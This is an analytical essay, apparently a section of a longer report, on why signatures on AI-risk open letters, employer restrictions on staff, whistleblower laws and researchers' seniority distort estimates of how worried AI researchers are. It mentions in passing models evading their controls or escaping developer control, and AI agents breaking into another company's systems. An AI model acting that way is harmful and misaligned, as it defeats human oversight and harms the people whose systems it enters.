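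The same calculation is nearly meaningless for Google because the result depends so much on which employees are counted. *Anthropic Aktie* mentions that Google employed about 80,000 people when its revenue first reached $100 billion a year. Google's 191 signers are about 0.24% of that old figure, but most of those employees had nothing to do with AI. If 5,000 people at Google worked on its most advanced models, a number invented for illustration, and all the signers were among them, the share would be about 3.8%, or 16 times as high.

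Anthropic's 12% is a share of everyone on the payroll, including people who never saw the letter. Dividing by the proportion who had seen it gives the share among those with a chance to sign:

| Anthropic staff who had seen the letter | Share of them who signed |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 12% |
| 75% | 15% |
| 50% | 23% |
| 25% | 46% |

Suppose half of Anthropic's staff never saw the letter. Then 533 people signed, about 1,770 saw it and didn't sign, and 2,300 had no opportunity to sign. If those 2,300 would have signed at the same rate as the others, support at Anthropic was 23%, double the apparent figure. Support was 12% if none of them would have signed, and 62% if all of them would have. Even the 62% estimate is based on counting everyone who saw the letter and didn't sign as disagreeing with it, though some of them may never sign things or may have wanted a stronger text.

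After the launch, the number of signatures rose from 1,134 to 1,324, or 17%. Most staff at these companies had presumably heard of the letter once it was in the news. If those who had missed it before launch were just as willing to sign, the rise implies that they made up only roughly 14% of staff. Had half the staff missed it, the total should have roughly doubled. The people who missed it may instead have been less willing to sign, which is plausible because colleagues who already care about the subject pass a letter to each other. Signing also seems less worthwhile once the news has moved on. In any of these cases, the figure for Anthropic probably stays well under 23%, or close to 14% if the company still accounted for 47% of the names.

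A signing share of 12–14% is compatible with the ESPAI finding that about 40% of researchers are concerned, but it would be equally compatible with 15% or 80%. It does show that more than a handful of people inside Anthropic wanted a way to slow AI development. Whether employees elsewhere felt the same is harder to judge from the counts, because the companies took different positions and signing is easier when the chief executive has signed too, as Anthropic's had. Axios reports that OpenAI's chief executive said his company had helped shape the wording. *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (Gold, 2026) quotes supportive statements from OpenAI and Anthropic, and reports that Meta declined to comment and Google did not immediately respond.

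### What the signers believed

A signature count gives the minimum number of people who hold a view only if the signers actually hold it, and a signature on a long letter is poor evidence that they do. Struckman and Kupiec asked signers of the pause letter why they had signed. They sent 143 emails to the first 100 signers with public addresses and nearly every early signer connected with MIT. They received 37 contributions and interviewed 21 signers. They wrote the study for a university course, and it was not peer reviewed.

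Almost none of these signers had much hope of a six-month pause. A large majority did not "envision the apocalyptic scenario" that parts of the letter warned about, as one anonymous respondent put it. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought that both the request and the reasons for it were wrong. Another signer admitted not having read the whole letter.

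Some signatories hoped the letter would give companies cover to be cautious without losing face to competitors. Others wanted regulators to pay attention or the public to understand how poorly anyone understood these systems. Their worries included misinformation, fraud, job losses and the concentration of power. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in Johannesburg, said he weighed up the decision and signed because "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

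The pause letter's total is a better minimum for the number of people uneasy about the speed of AI development, a concern every signer in the study shared. It can't serve as a minimum for the number who fear extinction, though some signers did. James Koppel, a software researcher, argued that even a 1% chance of AI eradicating humankind would be reason enough not to build it. By that reasoning, someone who puts the risk at 1% could sign a call to stop and still fall far short of the 10% needed to count as a concerned researcher, so a signature can't be translated into a probability.

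The 37 may look more sceptical than the full list of signers. Only 26% of the emails produced a contribution, and signers with reservations about the letter may have been keener to explain themselves than those who fully agreed with it. FLI had also courted the early signers, and people who later found the letter themselves may have agreed with more of it than people who signed because a colleague or an institute asked them to. Struckman and Kupiec acknowledge "unabashed sampling bias" and point out that they heard from nobody who had rejected the letter.

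Signers of the 2026 letter held equally mixed views. Danny Sawyer of Google wrote in his published comment that pacing AI could do more harm than good, but that he had signed because a planned attempt would be better than a panicked one. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet but wanted the option of slowing down. Joseph Krisciunas of OpenAI called his support "a bit of a conflicted endorsement". David Clyde of OpenAI, however, was "quite afraid" of every path without a negotiated slowdown in the near future. Jacob Coxon also signed six weeks before he resigned from Anthropic.

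Nobody can estimate from the comments how many signers resembled Sawyer and how many resembled Clyde, because only 70 of the 1,134 signers (about 6%) had left a public comment by the end of launch day, and people with unusual views in either direction have more reason to leave one.

The range of signatories is partly a result of good drafting. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, admired how the letter separated preparing to intervene from intervening, avoided words such as "pause" and "shutdown", and left out the full scale of the danger. People could sign without endorsing any particular view of the risks. But thezvi concluded that many employees at these companies "are terrified of what might happen next". Some clearly are, as the comments show. The signatures alone can't support that conclusion, because the drafting that attracted so many of them also let people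 sign without being terrified.

A letter with a demanding text gets fewer signatures, though each reveals more about the signer's views. The pause letter had a demanding text, yet some people signed it while rejecting much of it, so readers can't assume that strong wording keeps doubters from signing. The one-sentence extinction statement is the clearest of the three because signers had only one claim to accept. Even so, they could agree that the risk deserves priority without thinking it likely.

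### Letters from people who are less worried

Researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk write fewer open letters than concerned ones, so readers cannot compare lists of signatures from each side. The nearest equivalent in July 2026 to a letter from unconcerned researchers was one in favour of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Willison quotes its praise for the open-source tradition of learning from and improving existing technology, and notes that Anthropic was not among the signatories. The Indian Express' *OpenAI, Google, Meta staff sign letter calling for mechanisms to pace AI* describes Silicon Valley as divided between supporters and opponents of openness, with those asking for tools to pace AI as another camp.

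The open-weights letter is a poor measure of how many people are unconcerned about AI risk. Someone may support open models because they fear that a few companies will control AI, and still put the risk of extinction at 10%. The open-weights letter and the letter on pacing also share some supporters. The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI* notes that the pacing letter came days after the same labs had championed openness, although Anthropic, which supplied almost half of the pacing letter's signers, had not joined the open-weights letter.

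Researchers who are unconcerned about AI risk are likely to write fewer open letters. A letter needs a request, and someone who thinks extinction very unlikely often has nothing to ask for until somebody proposes restrictions. A researcher who sees a 30% chance of disaster has more reason to spend evenings emailing colleagues than one who sees a 0.1% chance. Concerned people can also rely on organisations that work to reduce these risks, such as FLI and the Center for AI Safety, whose staff write the text, recruit famous signers and check the names.

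People who reject a warning tend to do so individually. LeCun objected to the pause letter in a post, and Struckman and Kupiec cite an essay in which two critics, Kapoor and Narayanan, called the letter misleading and said it ignored "the real risks". Only two names appear on that essay, however many readers agree with it.

This asymmetry has limits. Companies that would lose money from regulation have a strong motive to organise against it, and they can lobby governments without collecting signatures. The open-weights letter suggests that people organise quickly when they expect a restriction. As governments propose more rules for AI, people who are less worried may write more letters, and a reader comparing the number of letters over time could mistake that for a change of opinion.

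Nobody seems to have measured how much less willing unconcerned researchers are to sign open letters, so signature counts alone don't show the relative size of the two camps. Suppose 1,000 researchers sign a warning and 250 sign a reply. The concerned camp would be four times as large if both groups were equally likely to sign, but the camps would be the same size if concerned researchers were four times as likely to sign.

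Pollsters can avoid this problem by showing people the text and letting them reject it, as they have already done with the extinction statement. The companies whose staff signed the letter on pacing in 2026 could do the same with that letter. An anonymous poll of 400 randomly chosen Anthropic employees, if nearly all of them answered, would measure support to within five percentage points.

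## How employers shape who speaks

When staff at Anthropic and OpenAI signed the July 2026 letter on pacing AI development, their companies supported it. A few years earlier, insiders who wanted to warn the public had to consider what their employer might do to them. An employer controls its staff's salaries and shares, decides which of their papers to release, and can influence whether they get their next job. It can therefore affect which of them speak publicly about risk, even if their views stay the same.

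Employers can influence what researchers say without threatening them. Geoffrey Hinton left Google in the spring of 2023 and said on Twitter that he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering how this affected Google. He added that the company had acted very responsibly, so he wasn't accusing it of gagging him. He seems to have held back out of ordinary loyalty, and the public heard less concern from him than he felt. About four weeks later he signed the Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement on extinction. TIME reported that Sam Altman, Demis Hassabis and Dario Amodei, who were all running AI companies at the time, signed it too. Company leaders can voice such concerns without resigning, partly because they decide how much embarrassment the company will accept.

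### OpenAI's exit agreements

In May 2024 the news site Vox reported that OpenAI's exit agreement forbade former employees from criticising the company for the rest of their lives, or even acknowledging that the agreement existed (quoted in Willison, 2024). Those who refused to sign, or who later broke the terms, could lose all their vested equity, meaning shares or similar units they had already earned. Vox thought this was likely worth millions of dollars. Start-up staff often accept lower salaries in the hope that their shares will become valuable, and a California employment lawyer quoted by Business Insider called the threat to take them back "egregious and unusual".

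A separation letter gave departing employees 60 days to sign a release or lose their vested units, according to an extract Hasnain posted from Vox's follow-up story. Some had only seven days to decide, according to a repost of the same story on North County Cruisers.

OpenAI's leaders said the threat to claw back vested equity had been an oversight. Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees* reproduces Altman's statement that the company had never done so and that he had not known about the provision. Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, acknowledged that it dated from 2019 and said his team had noticed it about a month earlier. Vox then published documents that made these accounts harder to believe, including incorporation papers that Altman had signed in April 2023 for the company that handles OpenAI's equity.

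Whether Altman knew about the clause matters for judging him, but it made little difference to who spoke, because departing employees had to decide based on the documents they were given. The absence of clawbacks doesn't show that the clause was harmless, since a company never has to carry out a threat that nobody defies.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on governance at OpenAI, refused to sign the agreement. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) write in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* that his refusal put nearly $2 million at risk, and that the company backed down in response to media coverage. It is unknown how many others signed, because the agreement also stopped them from saying so.

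The clause covered criticism of the company rather than opinions about AI. As written, it would have let a former employee tell a newspaper that AI might kill everyone, as long as she didn't add that OpenAI was making this more likely. But people who fear an AI disaster are often worried about how particular companies behave, and a cautious person with millions at stake would probably avoid the subject. Former employees who weren't worried about AI might also have had complaints, for example that OpenAI exaggerated the danger of its products to get attention. But people who think the company is endangering the world have more reason to criticise it than people who think it is doing fine.

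A hypothetical example shows how much this could matter. Of 100 people who leave a company, 40 are concerned about extinction. With no agreement, 8 of those 40 and 6 of the other 60 would talk to reporters, so 57% of the speakers would be concerned. If the agreement silences three quarters of the concerned speakers and none of the others, 2 concerned speakers and 6 others remain, and the share falls to 25%. Since the true share is 40%, the agreement would turn an overestimate of the leavers' concern into an underestimate.

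Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reports that on 23 May 2024 OpenAI told former employees it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed an exit agreement. It also promised to remove the non-disparagement language from its exit papers and release former staff from the ban on criticism "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual", meaning that OpenAI had also promised not to criticise the employee. Bloomberg describes those released as a majority of past employees, without giving numbers. Outsiders can't easily count the rest, because people who are forbidden to mention their agreements can't report that they are still bound by them.

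Some former staff have certainly become free to criticise OpenAI. In April 2025, twelve of them asked a federal judge to let them comment on Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company (Fortune, 2025). Their brief accused OpenAI of abandoning its nonprofit roots, which would almost certainly have broken a lifelong ban on criticism. The brief concerned OpenAI's mission and structure, so it is weak evidence of how many of the twelve fear extinction.

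### The Right to Warn letter

On 4 June 2024, twelve days after OpenAI changed its terms, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They listed risks ranging from deeper inequality and misinformation to losing control of AI systems, which could end in human extinction. They complained mainly that confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing such concerns to anyone except the companies that might be failing to address them.

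Seven of the thirteen signatories gave their names, and the rest signed anonymously. Of those seven, Jacob Hilton, Daniel Kokotajlo, William Saunders, Carroll Wainwright and Daniel Ziegler had left OpenAI, and Ramana Kumar had left Google DeepMind. Neel Nanda, who had previously worked at Anthropic, was still at Google DeepMind.

| | Signed by name | Signed anonymously |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Current employees | 1 (Google DeepMind) | 4 (all OpenAI) |
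| Former employees | 6 (five from OpenAI, one from Google DeepMind) | 2 (both OpenAI) |

Four of the five current employees hid their identity, compared with two of the eight former ones. If having left made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur by chance about one time in twelve, so the pattern is only suggestive. None of the signers still at OpenAI gave a name, though the company had apologised for its exit terms less than two weeks earlier.

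The signers asked AI companies to commit to four principles:

1. Companies would not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risk, or retaliate by withholding vested benefits.
2. They would provide a verifiably anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, with regulators and with a suitable independent organisation.
3. They would let current and former staff raise such concerns with the public too, as long as trade secrets stayed protected.
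4. They would not retaliate against people who publicly shared confidential information about risk after other routes had failed.

The fourth was the most contentious. The signers accepted that employees should first use an adequate anonymous process once one existed, but wanted staff to remain free to go to the public until then. Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell endorsed the letter, and none of them needed an AI company's permission.

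Journalists looking for revelations found few. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* notes that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in the accompanying newspaper story was that some employees believed Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 in Bing without proper testing, which Microsoft denied. Platformer suggests that the signers' agreements may have kept them from saying more. Alternatively, they may have had nothing more specific to say, and outsiders can't tell which is true.

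If the agreements reduced the number of warnings, they also made the remaining ones less informative. An employee can usually voice a general fear but not share the confidential test result that caused it. Audiences then hear the conclusion without the evidence, so insiders' concerns can seem vaguer than they are.

OpenAI replied that it was proud of its safety record. It also pointed to an anonymous integrity hotline and a new Safety and Security Committee, of which Altman was a member, according to The Decoder. The hotline meets at most part of the second demand, because the signers also wanted a route to regulators and an independent body.

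### Review of publications

Employers also decide which of their researchers' findings the public can read. In December 2020, Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that Google had added a review for papers on "sensitive topics". Eight current and former employees said this was in addition to the standard review, which checks for problems such as leaked trade secrets. Before one study of content recommendation came out, a senior manager told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Google declined to comment.

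According to VOA Learning English, the subjects that Google treated as sensitive included bias in its own services, the oil industry, China, Israel, COVID-19, location data and self-driving vehicles. Extinction isn't on VOA's list, so the policy would have affected research on present-day harms much more than the concerns about extinction that surveys such as ESPAI measure.

A dispute at OpenAI five years later also concerned near-term harms. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light*, Wired reported that the company had become "more guarded" about publishing negative findings from its economic research team, such as data on the jobs AI might replace. The dispute contributed to the departure of at least two researchers, including Tom Cunningham, who went to METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. In a farewell message,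 he described a tension between doing serious research and serving as a "de facto advocacy arm", according to eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research*.

OpenAI gives a different account. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Staffer Quits, Alleging Company's Economic Research Is Drifting Into AI Advocacy*, the company said it had hired a chief economist and widened the research to cover AI's uses, benefits and effects on society. Kwon had argued internally that OpenAI should act as a responsible leader and take responsibility for outcomes. An outsider would need to see the unpublished findings to know whether the company was suppressing bad news or choosing between projects.

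This kind of review blocks findings regardless of what their author thinks about extinction risk, so a researcher who puts that risk at zero can still have a paper on biased software blocked. Researchers who are worried about extinction lose more, however, because a paper documenting a dangerous failure would persuade people more than a statement of worry.

Publication rules also affect ESPAI, which reaches only people who publish, though the direction of the bias isn't obvious. A company may be more willing to publish safety research than details of how it trains its strongest models, because competitors gain less from it. The survey would then reach a larger share of its safety staff than of its other researchers, and the company would look more concerned about risk than it is. If managers instead hold back alarming safety results, the bias would run the other way.

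### Shares still to come, and the next job

OpenAI's exit papers put at risk shares that people had already earned, while current employees can lose shares they haven't earned yet. AI companies typically hand over shares gradually over several years, and someone who resigns or loses their job early forfeits the rest. If an employee has $2 million still to vest and thinks a public post carries a 5% risk of dismissal, her expected loss from posting is $100,000. She may decide that adding her concern to those already public isn't worth that much.

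Anyone who annoys the company can face that cost, whether or not they are worried about AI risk. But owning shares also gives people a reason to stay quiet about danger even if nobody threatens them, because a warning that leads to regulation can lower the shares' value. Former staff who keep their shares have the same incentive. Big Technology argued that the warnings of September 2026 could slow AI development and hurt OpenAI's and Anthropic's plans to go public. An employee who thinks AI is safe can say so without this conflict, because reassuring the public would probably help the share price.

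The deterrent is also weaker for people who are more worried. An employee who sees a 70% chance of catastrophe within three years has little reason to stay quiet until shares vest in four, while one who sees a 10% chance over several decades still has to plan for retirement. If the most alarmed employees therefore speak and the moderately concerned stay quiet, the public will overestimate how alarmed concerned employees usually are, even when it hears from too few of them.

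People who speak out may also worry about finding work. The Right to Warn signers wrote that some of them reasonably feared retaliation, given earlier cases in the industry. Only a few companies train the most advanced models, so an engineer who alarms several of them could have trouble continuing that work.

Big Technology argues the opposite, that speaking out against AI companies can help a career by leading to podcast appearances, book deals and jobs at lobby groups, though it adds that this doesn't invalidate the warnings. Both claims could be true of different people. A safety researcher can take her skills to a nonprofit, while a concerned engineer whose skills are mainly useful for building larger models has fewer places to go. The public would then hear disproportionately from safety staff, even if engineers were equally worried. Neither the signers nor Big Technology gives figures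 on how often critics lose or gain work, so the net effect is unclear.

A single dismissal can discourage other staff from raising concerns, even if they can't tell whether it was retaliation. Sayidali and colleagues describe a senior safety executive whom OpenAI fired in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company says the firing was unrelated to her objections and that she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies.

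### What whistleblower law protects

The United States has no single whistleblower law. As Sayidali and colleagues explain, the federal statute that protects warnings about a "substantial and specific danger" covers only government employees. Rules for private companies mostly protect people who report particular kinds of lawbreaking, and building a dangerous AI system is often legal.

California partly filled this gap with SB 53, signed in September 2025. Under the text on FindLaw, a company that develops the most advanced models may not punish a covered employee for reporting a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety from a catastrophic risk, or use a contract to prevent such a report, even if nobody has broken a law. Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a catastrophic risk as one that threatens death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than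 $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The risk must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

Under California's SB 53, only employees "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents" can report a danger of this kind. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* points out that a court could read this phrase to include everyone who works on information security, or only a few members of a safety team. The law doesn't cover contractors, though companies often hire them to test models for dangerous behaviour. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, blames late amendments for narrowing eligibility and weakening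 safeguards.

The law does help employees prove their case. Once a worker shows that a protected report contributed to her punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have acted the same way anyway. This would help in a dispute like the one over the dismissed OpenAI executive only if the warning qualified for protection, and a worry about child safety would rarely meet the threshold of 50 serious injuries. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, send monthly updates to the employee who made the report and share reports with directors every quarter. LawAI warns that companies could probably still work out who had written a report, especially if few people may use the channel. As of January 2026, OpenAI was the only company LawAI counted as publicly known to be large enough to have this duty.

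Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, in May 2025. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says that 22 groups wrote in support and that companies' alleged severance and secrecy agreements have a chilling effect on disclosures. In late September 2026 Grassley tried to fast-track the bill, but Congress had not passed it by early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The US Senate's *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* contains the text. It is broader than the Californian law in most respects:

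| | California's SB 53 | Proposed federal bill |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who can report a danger that breaks no law | Employees responsible for the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and contractors |
| What counts as a danger | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from one incident | Any substantial and specific danger to public safety, public health or national security that the company fails to address |
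| Who can receive the report | The state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone with authority inside the company | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress, or someone with authority inside the company |
| Telling the press or public | Not explicitly protected | Not explicitly protected |
| Consequences for the employer | Fine of up to $10,000, plus damages, court orders and legal fees | Reinstatement, double back pay and compensation |

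The federal bill would also ban blacklisting, which addresses the fear of becoming unhireable more directly than SB 53 does. However, a former employee would still have to show why employers weren't responding to her applications.

The European Union's whistleblower directive covers more people, including contractors and, as LawAI notes, family members. It also protects some disclosures to the public, for example when a breach may create an imminent danger. But it applies only to breaches of EU law, including the AI Act, so a concern about lawful conduct doesn't qualify.

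Three hypothetical employees of a large Californian developer show what whistleblower protections leave out. An engineer discovers that her company skipped a safety test promised in its published framework. She can report this to the attorney general whatever her job is, because breaking the framework violates SB 53. A safety researcher finds that a model can evade its controls in ways that could kill hundreds of people. He can report that too, though a contractor with the same finding couldn't count on protection. A third employee says on a podcast that she thinks the industry has a 20% chance of causing human extinction by 2040. Neither SB 53 nor the federal bill would protect her, because she told the public and because her concern is about the industry's future rather than a specific danger her employer poses today.

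Of the three, only the podcast guest directly changes what the public thinks AI researchers believe. Regulators may investigate the other two reports without ever publishing them. Stronger whistleblower laws could therefore greatly improve safety while barely changing the visible share of concerned researchers. They would raise that share indirectly if employees who felt secure reporting to regulators also spoke more openly in public.

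### When the employer agrees with the warning

In 2026 some of the companies began issuing the warnings themselves. On 12 September Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay urging a slower pace of AI development, and Altman, Hassabis and Musk agreed with him (WLRN, *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?*, 2026). Anthropic also circulated a draft federal law that would protect whistleblowers (Baker Botts, *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill*, 2026). Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, doubted that an industry-wide slowdown was necessary.

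The same opinion about AI risk could be safe to express at one company and awkward at another. An employee at Anthropic who worries about extinction can now repeat the chief executive's view, while a colleague who finds the idea absurd has to contradict him. At Meta, the worried employee disagrees with the boss.

When Jacob Coxon resigned, Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, wrote on X that Coxon was "correct" and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans", according to The Straits Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*. A company spokesperson responded that Anthropic would keep testing its models aggressively for dangerous capabilities and wanted to work with the industry on the pace of releases. Other staff could reasonably conclude that they would not get into trouble for saying the same thing as Hubinger.

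Signatures show a similar change. Four of the five current employees on the 2024 Right to Warn letter withheld their names, compared with 24% of the people who signed the 2026 letter on its first day. Five people are a small sample, and most of the gap is probably because the 2024 signers were criticising their employers, while the 2026 letter made a request of the US government. Employees sign more openly when their company approves of the text, as with the 2026 letter, so public statements are a poor guide to private views.

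The odds formula shows how large this effect could be. Suppose 40% of a company's researchers are concerned. While management dislikes warnings, concerned researchers are a third as likely to speak publicly as the others, so they make up 18% of those who speak. If management then starts issuing warnings itself and concerned researchers become three times as likely to speak as the others, their share rises to 67%, though nobody has changed their mind. An outsider who followed the company throughout would probably conclude that its researchers had become more worried. Some researchers may in fact have become more worried by 2026, when AI agents had broken into another company's systems, but outsiders can't use public statements to separate that from a change in what is safe to say.

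Employees who think their company worries too much about AI risk are hard to observe directly, because they rarely resign in protest or organise a letter and can do their work without saying anything. The surveys by O'Donovan and colleagues and by Severin Field give some indirect evidence that there are many such employees, since in both, industry researchers were more likely than others to call fears about AI exaggerated. However, both surveys covered industry in general and came before the companies changed their public position, so they can't show how many sceptics at Anthropic or OpenAI now keep quiet.

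Sceptics at these companies wouldn't necessarily suffer for speaking. Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic and Danny Sawyer of Google published their reservations under their own names. But both had signed the letter, which had no comment box for sceptics who rejected it altogether.

Worried employees still face limits on what they can say. Calling for the whole industry to slow down fits what Amodei and Altman say in public, but accusing one's own employer of recklessness does not. As he was leaving the industry, Coxon accused Anthropic and OpenAI of racing ahead irresponsibly. Hubinger, who stayed, wrote about the fear of extinction that he and his colleagues share.

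## How career stage affects who speaks and who answers

Jacob Coxon was 27 when he resigned from Anthropic, which makes him unusually young among the people best known for warning about AI. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell are decades older, and all three were eminent long before most of the public heard their warnings. In the 2023 wave of ESPAI, the most senior respondents were slightly less worried than the rest, although a newspaper reader could easily conclude that researchers grow more worried with experience.

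### Seniority and concern

Grace and colleagues measured seniority by citations, the year people started their PhD, and time in their current field. For each group, they report the share of respondents who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. This threshold is lower than the 10% that defines a concerned researcher.

| Group | Share giving at least 5% |
| --- | --- |
| All participants | 57.8% |
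| 100 or more citations | 62.3% |
| 1,000 or more citations | 59.0% |
| 10,000 or more citations | 56.3% |
| Started PhD by 2018 | 58.8% |
| Started PhD by 2013 | 58.5% |
| Started PhD by 2003 | 54.7% |
| 5 or more years in field | 54.4% |
| 10 or more years in field | 51.4% |
| 20 or more years in field | 48.0% |

The share falls steadily with time in the field but not with citations. Respondents with at least 100 citations were more worried than average, and those with at least 10,000 were only 1.5 points below average. The experience groups overlap, since someone with 20 years in the field appears in all three bottom rows, and this hides part of the contrast with newcomers. The median respondent had worked in their area of AI for five years, so about half should have five years or more. For the overall figure to reach 57.8%, the newer half must be at about 61%, which is 13 points above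 the people with 20 years' experience.

These differences could easily be chance, because the most senior groups were probably very small. Grace and colleagues don't report the groups' sizes, but when they split respondents into quarters by seniority for a related question, each quarter had only 36 to 65 people. The percentages imply at least 16 highly cited authors (nine of 16 is 56.3%) and at least 25 veterans (12 of 25 is 48.0%). With 25 people, chance alone could move the result by about 20 points either way. It would take roughly 100 veterans to tell 48.0% from 57.8%, and more than 4,000 highly cited authors to tell 56.3% from 57.8%. The whole survey had only 2,778 respondents.

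Grace and colleagues conclude that seniority had little effect on these answers, and two other surveys support this. In *Forecasting AI Progress*, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues (2022) analysed a 2019 survey of conference authors and found that neither citations nor years since a first degree significantly predicted when someone expected human-level AI. In Müller and Bostrom's older survey, the most-cited AI authors were about as worried as members of the Greek AI association.

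If worry does decline with time in the field, one possible reason is that researchers who started before 2003 have watched many confident predictions about AI fail. Another is that some newcomers may have entered the field because they were worried about AI. One survey can't separate the effects of ageing from differences between generations.

### Who answers the emails

Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to answer ESPAI as the average invitee, which implies a response rate of about 10% for that group. In the 2019 survey, Zhang and colleagues invited 2,652 authors and received 524 replies (20%), and those who replied also had lower h-indexes than those who didn't. (An h-index of 20 means that a researcher has published 20 papers with at least 20 citations each.) The researchers did not consider the differences a worrying bias.

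Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the AI company Hugging Face, ignored her ESPAI invitation. She told Scientific American that she generally doesn't reply to strangers who email "asking me to do more work". She guessed that surveys attract people who get less email and people who are keen to be heard, and that these are "more junior people". Her guess fits the response rates, but eminent researchers also decline for other reasons. Thomas Dietterich turned down the same survey because he disliked its questions.

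The underrepresentation of senior authors hardly changes the headline figure. If a fifth of the people invited had at least 1,000 citations, their response rate, 69% of the average, would make them about 14% of respondents. Even if they were ten percentage points less likely than everyone else to see a 5% risk, restoring them to a fifth of the sample would lower the overall result by only 0.6 percentage points.

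Mitchell worried about "the amount of wisdom captured" in the answers. ESPAI gives a first-year doctoral student's answer the same weight as a famous professor's. Readers who trust experience more might look only at the senior rows of the table, but those rows depend even more than the rest of the survey on who chose to reply, because about nine in ten highly cited authors did not.

### Whom reporters talk to

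Journalists have much more contact with established scientists than with beginners. In *Interactions with the Mass Media* (2008), Peters, Brossard and colleagues surveyed scientists in the United States, Japan, Germany, Britain and France and found that how often a scientist dealt with journalists depended on leadership roles, research productivity and personal attitude. The sample was 1,354 researchers, according to Backreaction's *Scientists and the Mass Media* (2008). All of them worked in epidemiology or stem cell research, and 69% had dealt with the press in the previous three years, according to National Geographic's *Scientists heart journalists?*. Thirty percent had done so at least five times.

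Later studies find similar results. *Beyond the ivory tower* found that Swiss professors in management positions had more contact with journalists, politicians and industry. Professors who used social media more also had more contact with journalists, but not with politicians or industry.

The difference between students and faculty is especially large. *Engagement present and future* compares how often each group deals with reporters and with the public, on a scale where 2 means less than once a year and 3 means a few times a year.

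| Average frequency of contact | With reporters | With the public |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Graduate students | 1.37 | 2.61 |
| Faculty | 2.42 | 3.15 |

The gap between students and faculty in contact with reporters is about twice as wide as the gap in contact with the public. Since students do talk to the public, they probably appear so rarely in the news partly because reporters don't know who they are. *University scientists' willingness to participate in public engagement*, which reviews earlier research, warns that early-career scientists' willingness to engage may not match what they do. In one study it cites, younger scientists were more willing to engage online, while in another, scientists later in their careers did more public scholarship.

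None of these studies was about AI researchers, and AI may be different because so much of the work happens inside a few famous companies. Coxon had only three years' experience, yet his resignation post got millions of views. Reporters could describe him by his employers instead of his citations. An equally worried doctoral student at an ordinary university would have had a much smaller audience.

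A hypothetical field of 1,000 researchers shows how seniority can affect surveys and news coverage differently. The field has 900 junior and 100 senior researchers, and 60% of juniors and 50% of seniors see at least a 5% risk. Survey organisers get replies from 15% of juniors and 10% of seniors, while reporters quote 1% of juniors and 20% of seniors.

| | Juniors | Seniors | Share who see at least a 5% risk |
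| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Whole field | 900 | 100 | 59% |
| People who answer the survey | 135 | 10 | 59% |
| People in the news | 9 | 20 | 53% |

The survey sample is overwhelmingly junior and researchers in the news are mostly senior, but the shares of junior and senior researchers who are worried differ by only six points. A preference for senior researchers would, if anything, make those in the news look slightly less worried than the field. So if 80% of the researchers in the news were worried, seniority could not be the reason, and worried researchers would have to be about three and a half times as likely to appear as unworried ones of the same rank.

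### What speaking costs at each stage

A doctoral student has little status to lose but depends heavily on a few people. Her supervisor writes her references, and faculty in the focus groups behind *Public engagement* described how mentors can encourage or discourage public engagement. She may also want a job at one of the companies she would be criticising. But she can still change direction easily, and a public warning might help her if she hopes to work on AI safety.

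An untenured academic has a few years to publish enough to keep her job. *Waving through a window*, a study of agricultural researchers, notes that faculty have had to put papers and grants ahead of communicating with the public, because they had little time and few professional incentives for outreach. Other scientists criticized some who tried. An AI researcher who warns about extinction could expect similar criticism. In the 2023 ESPAI, 55% of respondents who got the question thought that people's concerns about future AI risks came largely or almost entirely from misunderstandings of AI research. Some of those respondents presumably sit on hiring and tenure committees.

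The evidence that tenure makes a difference is weak, though. The focus groups in *Public engagement* showed no meaningful difference between faculty with and without tenure, and participants thought graduate students and junior faculty were making the culture more favourable to engagement. But focus groups are better at finding themes than measuring differences, and these discussed public engagement in general, which is much safer for researchers than telling a newspaper that their field may kill everyone.

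For a company engineer, the biggest risk of speaking publicly may be financial, because of unvested shares and confidentiality terms. The risk is much smaller if her chief executive is issuing the same warning.

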